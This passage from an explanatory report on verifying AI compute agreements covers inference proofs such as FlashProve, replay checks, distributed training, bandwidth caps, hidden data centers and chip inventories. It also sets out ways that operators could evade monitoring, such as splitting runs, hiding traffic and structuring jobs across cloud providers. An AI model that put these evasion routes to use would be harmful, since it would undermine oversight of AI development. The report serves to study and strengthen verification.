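The larger building still needs new weights. Sending it a full copy of a 2-terabyte model every ten minutes would require an average of about 27 Gb/s. A site that serves customers would normally load new weights only when the company changed the model or added machines, so large transfers at regular intervals would be a good reason to ask questions. But the operator could reduce the average to about 4.4 Gb/s by updating the weights once an hour, or could train only a small part of the model and send only that part.

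The attempts themselves are harder to notice. At Cankaya's estimated rate for a pod, 100,000 chips would generate about 150 million tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 5 Gb/s, a small fraction of the estimated 300 Gb/s for serving customers. Destination is a better signal than volume, because training attempts all go to one place while answers to customers go to many. An operator could still route the attempts through an intermediary, or score them on site and send out only the best. If the training chips were in the same building, nothing would have to leave it.

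The prompts might also look unusual, with many attempts at the same task, but testing a finished model would produce the same pattern. Dean and Larsen put these attempts in the same category as tests and internal coding agents, so their log needs a separate entry for whether the work feeds into training.

Checking against a list of approved models is more reliable. If the site may run only one registered version of a model, every answer the verifier samples must match that version. An operator that updated the weights every ten minutes would be running unapproved versions. The verifier could detect this without knowing where the training chips were, as long as its test could distinguish one version from the next.

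This doesn't help if an approved model stays fixed while another model learns from its answers. No new weights arrive, the training may happen months later, and the answers may leave the site through an ordinary sale to a customer. The company might also paraphrase them first. Dean and Larsen would still count the paraphrased answers as "trained on", but a verifier who searched the training data for matching text could easily miss them. It would be better to start at the training cluster and require the operator to show where its data came from. Shavit's training records would help because they list the data in order.

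### Matching an answer to a model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two steps in generating each token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and then the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A verifier with the same random numbers can repeat the second step exactly, but rounding may slightly change the probabilities when the first step is repeated.

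The verifier can give the model the recorded answer and check each token in turn, instead of letting the model write a new answer. One difference then can't change everything that follows. Suppose that there are only two possible next tokens, A and B, and that the software picks A if a random number between 0 and 1 is below A's probability:

- The operator's machine gave A a probability of 0.600, and the verifier's machine gives it 0.599. They pick different tokens only if the random number falls between the two, which happens once in 1,000 tokens.
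- A cheaper model gives A a probability of 0.500. It disagrees with the verifier's machine about once in ten tokens.

In a 1,000-token answer, the honest operator's output would have about one mismatch and the cheaper model's about 100. If the verifier accepted up to ten mismatches, about one honest answer in 100 million would fail, and the cheaper model would almost never pass. Real differences vary from token to token, so the verifier has to measure them before setting the limit.

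*DiFR* (2025) tested this kind of replay with shared random numbers and found it highly effective at detecting even subtle errors in how a provider runs a model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applied a tolerance to smaller blocks of the calculation. Each check starts from the inputs that the serving software recorded, so rounding differences don't build up from one block to the next. On five models, the check wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks, mostly matrix multiplications, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about two in a million for those blocks. Song is an independent researcher, and other groups would need to repeat the test on the systems that large companies use.

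Very similar models are still hard to tell apart. A single step of reinforcement learning may change a model's output probabilities by no more than rounding does, in which case a short answer wouldn't be enough to tell which version produced it. *A system overview* suggests also recording hashes or compressed copies of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. These contain more information than the chosen tokens and could distinguish two models that wrote the same answer.

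Small software differences can also break the check. When a filter leaves only one possible token, some serving software, such as Ollama, picks it without using a random number. If the verifier's software uses one anyway, the two machines will use different random numbers for the rest of the answer, even if the model is the right one. Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. *DiFR* did not test this method, and each variant would need its own checking procedure and perhaps additional records. *DiFR* therefore recommends that providers adopt standard software and sampling methods, which is sensible if regulators want to check many companies.

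Song points out that checks by replay also require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. A government could have machines in a sealed room use all three under the arrangement described earlier. A customer or an outside safety evaluator would normally have only the visible part of the prompt.

### How to prove an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a particular model produces a particular output from a particular prompt. *A system overview* treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed room once they are good enough. They have improved quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, notes that they historically took many orders of magnitude longer than inference.

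Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, explains its main ingredients. In simplified form, a proof of this kind works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The provider runs the model using only whole numbers and keeps a record of every intermediate result.
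3. A set of equations ties each result to the weights and to the results before it. All of them hold only if the whole calculation is correct.
4. The provider expands the record with an error-correcting code and commits to the expanded version. The code makes any two different records disagree in a large share of places, so a false number can't stay hidden in one spot.
5. A hash of what the provider has committed to determines which random places the verifier checks. The provider can't predict them while it is preparing the record.
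6. Random values mixed into the record prevent those places from revealing the weights.

Whole numbers are necessary because the equations need one correct answer for every step, which ordinary floating-point rounding doesn't guarantee.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these results:

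| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Overhead per GPU | About 72 times across the tests, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

An older system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

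Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's overhead is measured relative to prompt processing. Generating an answer usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead would probably be lower for requests with long answers. Proving everything that a large cluster served would still take far too much computation.

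A verifier doesn't need a proof of every answer, though. As with the traffic records, 300 random samples would probably be enough to catch an operator that used a forbidden model for 1% of its answers. At FlashProve's measured speed, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, and a processor with 24 threads could check the proofs in 85 minutes. The operator would have to commit to its answers before the verifier chose the sample, and the hashes from network taps would provide that commitment. For this purpose, the computation that the proofs require is a much smaller obstacle than their limited coverage.

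### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. Ticong reports that checking every token in a reply did not measurably affect speed. But Solberg notes that this option applies a looser test than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

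The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, but companies normally serve a floating-point version. Ticong describes a test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. According to Solberg, FlashProve's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate. An honest company that served the floating-point version would therefore fail a strict check almost every time.

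Infobae lists other limits from Anthropic's report. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with models that use just part of their network for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's structure, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security properties with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, but Help Net Security notes that these guarantees don't automatically extend to the fast programs people would use.

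A proof also doesn't show when the operator ran the model or on which chips. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tests proofs of randomly chosen parts of a calculation, warns that proving a replay is not evidence that the original run took place. An operator could prove every answer it declared and still run a forbidden model on other chips. Finding that work would still require taps and an account of all chip-hours.

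Anthropic sees a role for these proofs in regulation. According to Infobae, they could help regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that they could help verify compliance with rules to slow AI development. Both uses are plausible, but neither could begin with the current prototype, because companies would have to serve a version of their models that the prototype can prove.

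### Changing the model or loosening the proof

Companies could remove the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to their users. Solberg's system, Sable, includes serving software for this. Answering one request at a time, it was slightly faster than a common 8-bit floating-point version, but with 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of that version's speed. The whole-number version of the model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 1.4 points lower than the 16-bit version on a standard knowledge test.

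A Sable proof covers every token in a reply, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a fixed seed. Proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and proofs take 41–50 times as long as inference. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal them completely. Each proof is also larger than 100 MB. Solberg therefore recommends it for models with public weights and for auditors who can handle large files.

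Song instead leaves the company's serving software unchanged. A background program proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, with a tolerance for rounding. This suits companies better, but the guarantee is weaker. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and take about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Song argues that a provider who switched to a cheaper model would normally change most of the computation, so even the default would catch the most likely kinds of fraud against customers. A state trying to evade a treaty would have more reason to stay just below the limit.

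Song's system is also at an earlier stage. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 4 Maverick has.

### Approved models and forbidden uses

Even a perfect proof of a model's identity would not reveal a banned use, because the model and the calculation are both legitimate. *A system overview* describes banned use as the hardest violation to detect. The evidence is in the text of the prompts and answers, so machines in the sealed room could run an agreed classifier on sampled conversations and release only the classifier's result.

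Such conversations may be very rare. If one in 10,000 was part of a banned influence campaign, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one. *A system overview* expects automatic screening of millions of AI jobs a day. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 100 from the campaign. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 permitted conversations, it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so investigators would have to look for patterns among the flagged conversations. An operator could make this harder by splitting the campaign into requests that each looked harmless.

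Verifying limits on internal use requires knowing who sent a prompt, which its text may not reveal. A network tap at the edge of the site could show that a request came from the company's offices, but it would miss requests from a coding agent running in the same building as the model. The company could also send requests through an outside firm that looked like a customer. The verifier would need to compare the company's account records with traffic inside the site and with payments from its largest customers. Even then, a request to fix software can look the same whether it comes from a customer or from an agent building the company's next model.

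## Can training be split up or hidden from cluster monitoring?

Meters, taps and inspections work only at sites the verifier knows about, and they work best when a whole training run takes place at one such site. An operator might split a run among many sites, rent chips from several cloud providers, or leave a site undeclared. Developers have already trained mid-sized models over ordinary internet connections, though this wastes a lot of computation at larger scales.

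### Why training normally needs fast links

In ordinary training, developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model. At every step, the groups must average their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, to keep the copies identical.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. Its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes, and each group has to send and receive that much in every step. If a step takes ten seconds, each group needs a connection of more than 250 gigabytes a second. Sending the gradients once over an internet connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 30 hours.

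A method from 2023 called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the exchanges less frequent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, explains how it works:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the sites average the differences.
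4. The sites use the average to update the shared weights, and every site continues from there.

With M sites, the average in step 3 is:

average difference = (1/M) × Σ (old weights − new weights at site m)

If the sites exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also sends only one part of the model at a time while training continues, which avoids large bursts of traffic. With all these methods, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model usually learns less from the same computation.

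The Google paper's method also lets each group of chips train at its own speed. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, so one broken machine doesn't stop the rest. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips did useful work 40% of the time with conventional training and 86% of the time with the new method, using 16 groups. This gives honest developers a good reason to adopt low-communication training, so a verifier can't treat it as a sign of cheating.

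Developers may also join several large data centers with fast cables. *multicluster training*, a page on a researcher's own site, notes that Nvidia has proposed adding communication between data centers to its standard networking software, and infers that the technique is becoming mainstream. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites a study in which Epoch AI judged it feasible to link 23 large data centers over 4,800 kilometers of cable. Sites of that size would be easy to find, so a verifier's main difficulty is adding up the work done across them. Low-communication training is harder to monitor because it can work with much smaller sites and slower links.

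### The largest runs over the internet

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

Covenant-72B was still the largest published training run over the internet in May 2026, according to Rahman. It used about 1/200 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in some laws. The 100,000-chip cluster from the 29-day example could do that much computation in less than three and a half hours.

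*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Compressing the updates by a factor of 146 and exchanging them only once every 30 steps cut the amount of data exchanged by a factor of more than 4,000.

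The chips spent 94.5% of their time calculating, compared with 82.1% in INTELLECT-1, so they lost little time waiting for the network. The loss in model quality is harder to determine. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after training in a data center on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored lower, with 80.6% against 84.3%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training methods. A fair test would require training the same model both ways.

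### A speed limit between groups of chips

Because training needs so much communication, a verifier could cap the speed of the links between small groups of chips while leaving the links inside each group fast. Each group could then serve its own copy of a model, but the groups could not easily train a model together. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Kulp and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set".

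Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would need only about 1.4 megabytes a second of bandwidth, even if each chip handled 10,000 tokens a second. Training the same model would need more than 100,000 times as much.

They tested the idea in a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supervised by Aaron Scher, coauthor of Scher and Thiergart's report. The test cluster had two machines, each with two A100s, connected by a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

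| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2,000–3,000 MB/s |
| Training one of them with DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | None most of the time, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB/s |
| Generating images | Up to about 0.7 MB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still stood out clearly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, which separated all training from all serving in this test.

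They used this limit only to raise an alarm and don't report a training run under an enforced cap. They expect that a reasonable cap would slow training by a factor of perhaps 100. For a model with a trillion parameters, the 16-bit gradients take up 2 terabytes, and sending them at 1 MB/s would take 23 days. Compression as strong as Covenant-72B's would reduce this to about eight hours. At five seconds a step, there would still be about 5,500 steps between exchanges, compared with 30 for Covenant-72B and 500 in the DiLoCo test. A cap would therefore probably slow training a great deal, though much less with compression than without it.

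The right cap also depends on what a site serves. Serving images came close to the cap at only one request every two seconds, and a busy commercial site would produce many more. A verifier would have to give such a site a higher cap, which would leave more room for hidden training. Even a text site would exceed the cap whenever it loaded a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the verifier could allow occasional bursts, or check each model on a trusted server before it enters the group.

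The same cap would slow reinforcement learning if the training machines had to send a full set of new weights to the machines that generate attempts. But the test did not include reinforcement learning or fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model, and both can need much less traffic than ordinary training. A cap also would not affect training inside a single group. As with network taps, this limitation matters mostly for lower thresholds and for very large groups.

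Caps would be cheaper and more private than network taps because nobody would have to record or explain what the groups send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the software would take a few person-weeks to install. But their monitor ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have made it report false numbers. Amodo Design, the engineering firm that is also studying network taps, has built a prototype that enforces limits with separate network processors. A rival government would need enforcement of that kind, along with evidence that no other links existed.

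### What a run across many small sites would cost

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, used a simulation to estimate how much an operator would have to spend to train a model across many small sites. In the simulation, the run can last up to two years, and each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s and an internet connection of 100 megabits a second. The 16-H100 limit comes from a proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require countries to register every cluster above 16 H100s. The cluster threshold in the 2023 US order was thousands of times higher.

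| Training compute, after losses from splitting | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Compute a single cluster would need for a model of the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column comes from this formula:

equivalent compute = operations performed × η × χ

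The factor η covers the losses from splitting the run, mainly because the copies of the model diverge. The factor χ covers the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of computation, since a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large one. In the largest run, η is 0.39 and χ is 0.21, so the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to produce a model as good as one cluster could train with 2.1 × 10^25, about a twelfth as many.

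Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's best, but the simulation only weakly supports this. The simulated run uses 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and Grok 3 used about 17 times as much. Better algorithms would make the new model stronger than GPT-4. Rahman notes that developers often choose small models because they are cheaper to run, but this one would train on about 51 times as much text as is ideal for its size.

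The simulation also extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind Rahman's main efficiency estimates, which used at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters. A later comparison with Covenant-72B suggested that some of the assumptions were too pessimistic. Other assumptions favor the operator, who never runs out of training data or has to wait for a slow site. Rahman considers the figures above 10^26 FLOP highly uncertain, but is confident that distributed training could exceed the thresholds.

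The results also suggest what a cap on link speeds might achieve. With connections of 10 megabits a second, slightly faster than the proposed 1 MB/s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. The effect would probably be smaller in a data center with a cap, where each group could have more than 16 chips. Rahman rejects limits on ordinary internet connections, which would burden everyone else and be easy for a well-funded operator to avoid. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's caps would apply only inside monitored data centers.

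Transformer's newsletter article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues for less concern because few companies can afford many small data centers, so a government could watch those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share information. Rahman's figures support this for training runs of 10^26 FLOP. But many companies could spend $31 million on a run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and even more could afford $1.6 million for a run of 10^24.

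### One run, several cloud providers

Seferis and Fist compare compute structuring, in which a customer divides a job among several cloud providers, to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones that nobody has to report. The customer might use the providers one after another, passing on the partly trained model each time, or use them all at once and exchange updates between them.

Seferis and Fist propose a way to link the parts:

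1. Each provider verifies its customers' identities. For each job, it records the largest number of operations the chips could have performed, the speed of the cluster, and the speed of the links between machines.
2. The provider marks the job as possible training if any of the three is above a set limit.
3. The providers, or a regulator, put together all the marked jobs of each customer.
4. They add up jobs that ran one after another. They also add up jobs that ran at the same time if these exchanged more than a set amount of data.
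5. If the total is too high, someone inspects the jobs.

The limit for a single job has to be much lower than the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a rule that applies at 10^26. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. If nine providers each added up all of a customer's operations and reported any total that reached 10^24, a customer who stayed below the limit at all nine would complete less than a tenth of a 10^26-operation run.

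A low limit also catches many innocent customers. A thousand of the example's chips would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days, and a site as large as Abilene has room for about a thousand customers of that size at once. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect few companies to be able to afford such large jobs. That assumption looks weaker now that data centers are much bigger.

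The providers would also have to share information with each other or with a regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* says one provider could fairly easily detect a run spread across its own data centers, but that it would be hard for several providers to combine their data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects that providers could look for parallel jobs by monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses, but would struggle to do so without sharing what they find. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer numbers instead of names to protect privacy. Every provider, including those in other countries, would need to use the same number for the same customer, so governments would have to cooperate. Seferis and Fist see this cooperation as the main challenge.

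Low-communication training weakens the method further. When Seferis and Fist wrote their paper, developers had shown that such training worked for models with up to a billion parameters, and Covenant-72B has 72 billion. Seferis and Fist expected regular exchanges between sites to leave a recognizable pattern, but INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that operators can change this interval. Seferis and Fist name training with almost no communication as the one case in which their method fails.

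*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* raises another objection: the scheme fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each provider. Seferis and Fist have a good answer for large jobs. A customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations it needs, so the provider can mark the job without knowing what it computes. This answer doesn't work for jobs small enough to stay below every limit. With sites as small as Rahman's, a customer could also use companies much too small to count among the ten large providers.

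The method's most basic weakness is that it starts with a customer's identity. If several companies secretly work together, their jobs appear to belong to different customers, so nobody adds them up. Providers would have to find out who owns and pays for each company, which is also the main difficulty with the US export rule on remote access.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Cloud records and caps on links don't help with a data center the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, divides enforcing an agreement into keeping known sites under control, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. It concludes that finding hidden sites fails first as sites get smaller.

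| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the other two estimates |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

The data center counts are 2023 estimates, and the first range has only a 70% chance of including the true figure. There are probably more data centers now.

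Satellite images can often reveal a 10 MW site because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building its size. The chips need only about 2,000 square meters, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. This method doesn't work for a 1 MW site, because many ordinary buildings have similar cooling equipment.

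The evidence for a cutoff near 10 MW comes from one program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its test but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that this doesn't establish a lower limit, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar problem. Unlike most businesses, a data center uses a lot of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and many factories also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 0.1 MW site uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. If a search of a million such businesses wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would have 1,000 false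 leads. A fast power meter might detect the rhythm of training, but inspectors would need a reason to suspect the building before installing one.

Rahman's sites would be even smaller. With the multipliers from the 29-day example, each site's 16 H100s would need about 23 kilowatts, less than a quarter of the smallest size in the table. Searching for thousands of such sites one at a time would be impractical. A verifier would do better to look for what connects them, such as the company that bought the chips or the people who maintain them.

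These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* says that if someone is, even sites with 10,000–100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. It also notes that little research exists on this question. A treaty that relied only on satellites and power records would therefore leave some doubt about whether a hidden site as large as the 100,000-chip cluster existed.

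### What a chip inventory adds

Inspectors searching for data centers can never show that they have found them all, because nobody knows how many exist. A chip inventory avoids this problem because it starts from the number of chips manufactured. If factories have made 20 million chips and inspectors can account for 19 million, a million are missing, even if nobody knows where they are.

*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how large that gap is today. Epoch AI's list of large data centers covers the sites of about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Its data identifies the owners of 15.7 million chips, or 78%. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these with more work, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

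That number sets an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is very high, since a million H100s would match the whole Abilene site. An inventory would have to be far more complete to rule out a large secret run.

New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. Only TSMC can package the leading AI chips at scale, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors recorded every chip from the factory to its data center, they would need to search for hidden sites mainly at the start of an agreement, to find the chips that already existed. In the worst case, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

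An inventory works particularly well against distributed training, which needs more chips for the same result. In Rahman's largest simulated run, the operator needs the equivalent of about 75,000 H100s for up to two years. The 100,000-chip cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days without the losses from splitting, and would produce a much better model.

Spreading a run over more chips wouldn't help an operator escape random chip inspections either. Shavit proves this for the plan in which each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its work. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, about 94,500 of the 100,000 chips would hold at least one after 29 days. If the operator instead used a million chips for 2.9 days, each chip would be less likely to hold a snapshot, but about 252,000 chips would have one, so an inspector picking chips at random would be more likely to find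 a chip with a snapshot. Like Shavit's other results, the proof depends on a complete inventory.

Rahman rates several measures against distributed training. The ratings are judgments and don't come from the simulation.

| Measure | Effect against companies and other private groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
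| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on ordinary internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. Whistleblowers are more likely in a distributed run because installing and repairing machines at thousands of sites takes many people. The rule on memory would close a gap in existing proposals, which define a large cluster only by its speed. A group of chips can be slow enough to avoid registration and still have enough memory for a large model. Rahman calculates that requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

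Most older chips can't support the location checks in the first row, and an operator could combine these chips with newer ones in the same distributed run. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which might become useful for forbidden training as algorithms improve.

An inventory also has to record when chips break and what happens to them. If owners could not account for 1% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be missing, enough for two of the example's clusters. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips or witness their destruction instead of accepting a company's report that it threw them away.

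## What does monitoring expose about companies and their users?

An inventory complete enough to rule out a hidden cluster would also show a rival government how many AI chips a country has and where it keeps them. Meters, network taps and company logs reveal sensitive information too, even if nobody reads any prompts or copies any model weights.

### What each record reveals

Monitoring exposes some information about companies and their users even when it works as intended. It exposes more only if a protection fails, for example if someone gets data out of a sealed room.

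| Record | What it reveals even if everything works | What it could reveal if a protection failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip snapshots | Number, type and owner of the chips, and where inspectors found them | Model weights, training data and settings |
| Chip telemetry | When a chip is busy and with what kind of work, and possibly the model's structure | Which customer's job was running |
| Facility power | Capacity of the site, outages, and possibly the start and end of training runs | Length of each training step |
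| Network recordings | Amount and timing of traffic | Prompts, answers, model weights and training data |
| Company logs | How the company divides its compute and, to the auditor, its customers and projects | Customers' names, spending and conversations, to anyone who obtains the log |

Basic facts about a site are more sensitive for some sites than for others. Analysts already estimate Abilene's capacity from satellite images and permits, so declaring it would reveal little. Declaring the capacity of a military data center could reveal that the site exists.

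Companies would probably worry more about timing and design. Suppose a competitor obtained detailed power readings for the 29-day run on 100,000 chips. The readings could show when the run ended, and therefore roughly when to expect a new model. If the power rose and fell every 4.8 seconds, each training step would take about 1.9 × 10^20 operations at the cluster's rate of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the competitor also guessed that each step used 32 million tokens, the usual formula would give the size of the model:

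1.9 × 10^20 ÷ (6 × 32 million) ≈ 10^12 parameters

The guess about tokens could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make the estimate wrong by the same factor. But the competitor would have learned all this without seeing any of the company's data.

Users have the most to lose from logs that contain their conversations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable after users shared them. Data brokers also reportedly sold chatbot transcripts that included patient information from healthcare workers. Neither leak came from a monitoring scheme, but a log of every conversation at a large AI company would be an obvious target for thieves.

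### How sensors can reveal a model's structure

A sensor can reveal the structure of the neural network running on a chip, as well as how busy the chip is. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor next to a GPU's power cable and used its signal to reconstruct the order, type and size of the layers in several neural networks, including an image-recognition network with 101 layers.

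The researchers had to measure the signal within a few millimeters of the cable and know the size of the inputs, and they got the best results after practicing on the same type of GPU. The signal depended on the kind of calculation, not the numbers in it, so it didn't expose the weights or the content of the inputs.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the power and temperature readings that an Nvidia A40 gives to ordinary users, so they didn't need physical access. Cloud providers can divide one GPU among several customers, but these readings cover the whole chip, so one customer might learn about another's model.

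The researchers tested eight public language models from four families, each with at most about 3 billion parameters. Their software identified the right family 89% of the time on average, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common family in the recordings. Within two families, it also identified the number of layers or of attention heads (the parts of a model that relate words to each other) without a mistake. It identified families almost as accurately when other jobs were running on the same chip.

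Neither study shows that a sensor could reconstruct an unknown frontier model. Chaudhuri and colleagues' software only had to choose among models it had seen before, and a frontier model runs on many chips at once. But a company can't assume that power readings are harmless just because they contain no text.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia, which replied that telemetry should be off for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. That advice complicates plans to monitor chips through their telemetry, because the customers with the most to protect would switch off the readings the verifier needs.

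A company could also reveal secrets without giving the verifier much assurance. Kimpson and colleagues showed that power draw alone only weakly limits how much computation could be hidden, so a detailed power recording might reveal something about a declared model without ruling out a large undeclared one.

### Protections and what they cost

Coarser readings are the simplest protection, but readings too coarse for monitoring to work can still reveal confidential information. In simulations, a facility meter that took one reading a second missed most training runs, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues could identify models on a single chip with only a few readings a second. Measuring a whole building protects more because the signals of many jobs mix, but it also makes smaller training runs harder to find.

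An operator could let a trusted device analyze detailed readings on site and release only a verdict. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a verifier who could choose the questions freely could still learn a lot, since 40 answers are enough to identify one possibility among a trillion. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, which would make it harder to investigate anything unexpected.

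AI companies have a similar problem when they want to check private conversations for misuse. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in which software reviews the conversations and can disclose only safety signals that OpenAI defined in advance. The paper warns that even these signals contain information from users and may reveal more than intended. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this exposure for some checks, but they are still too limited for routine use.

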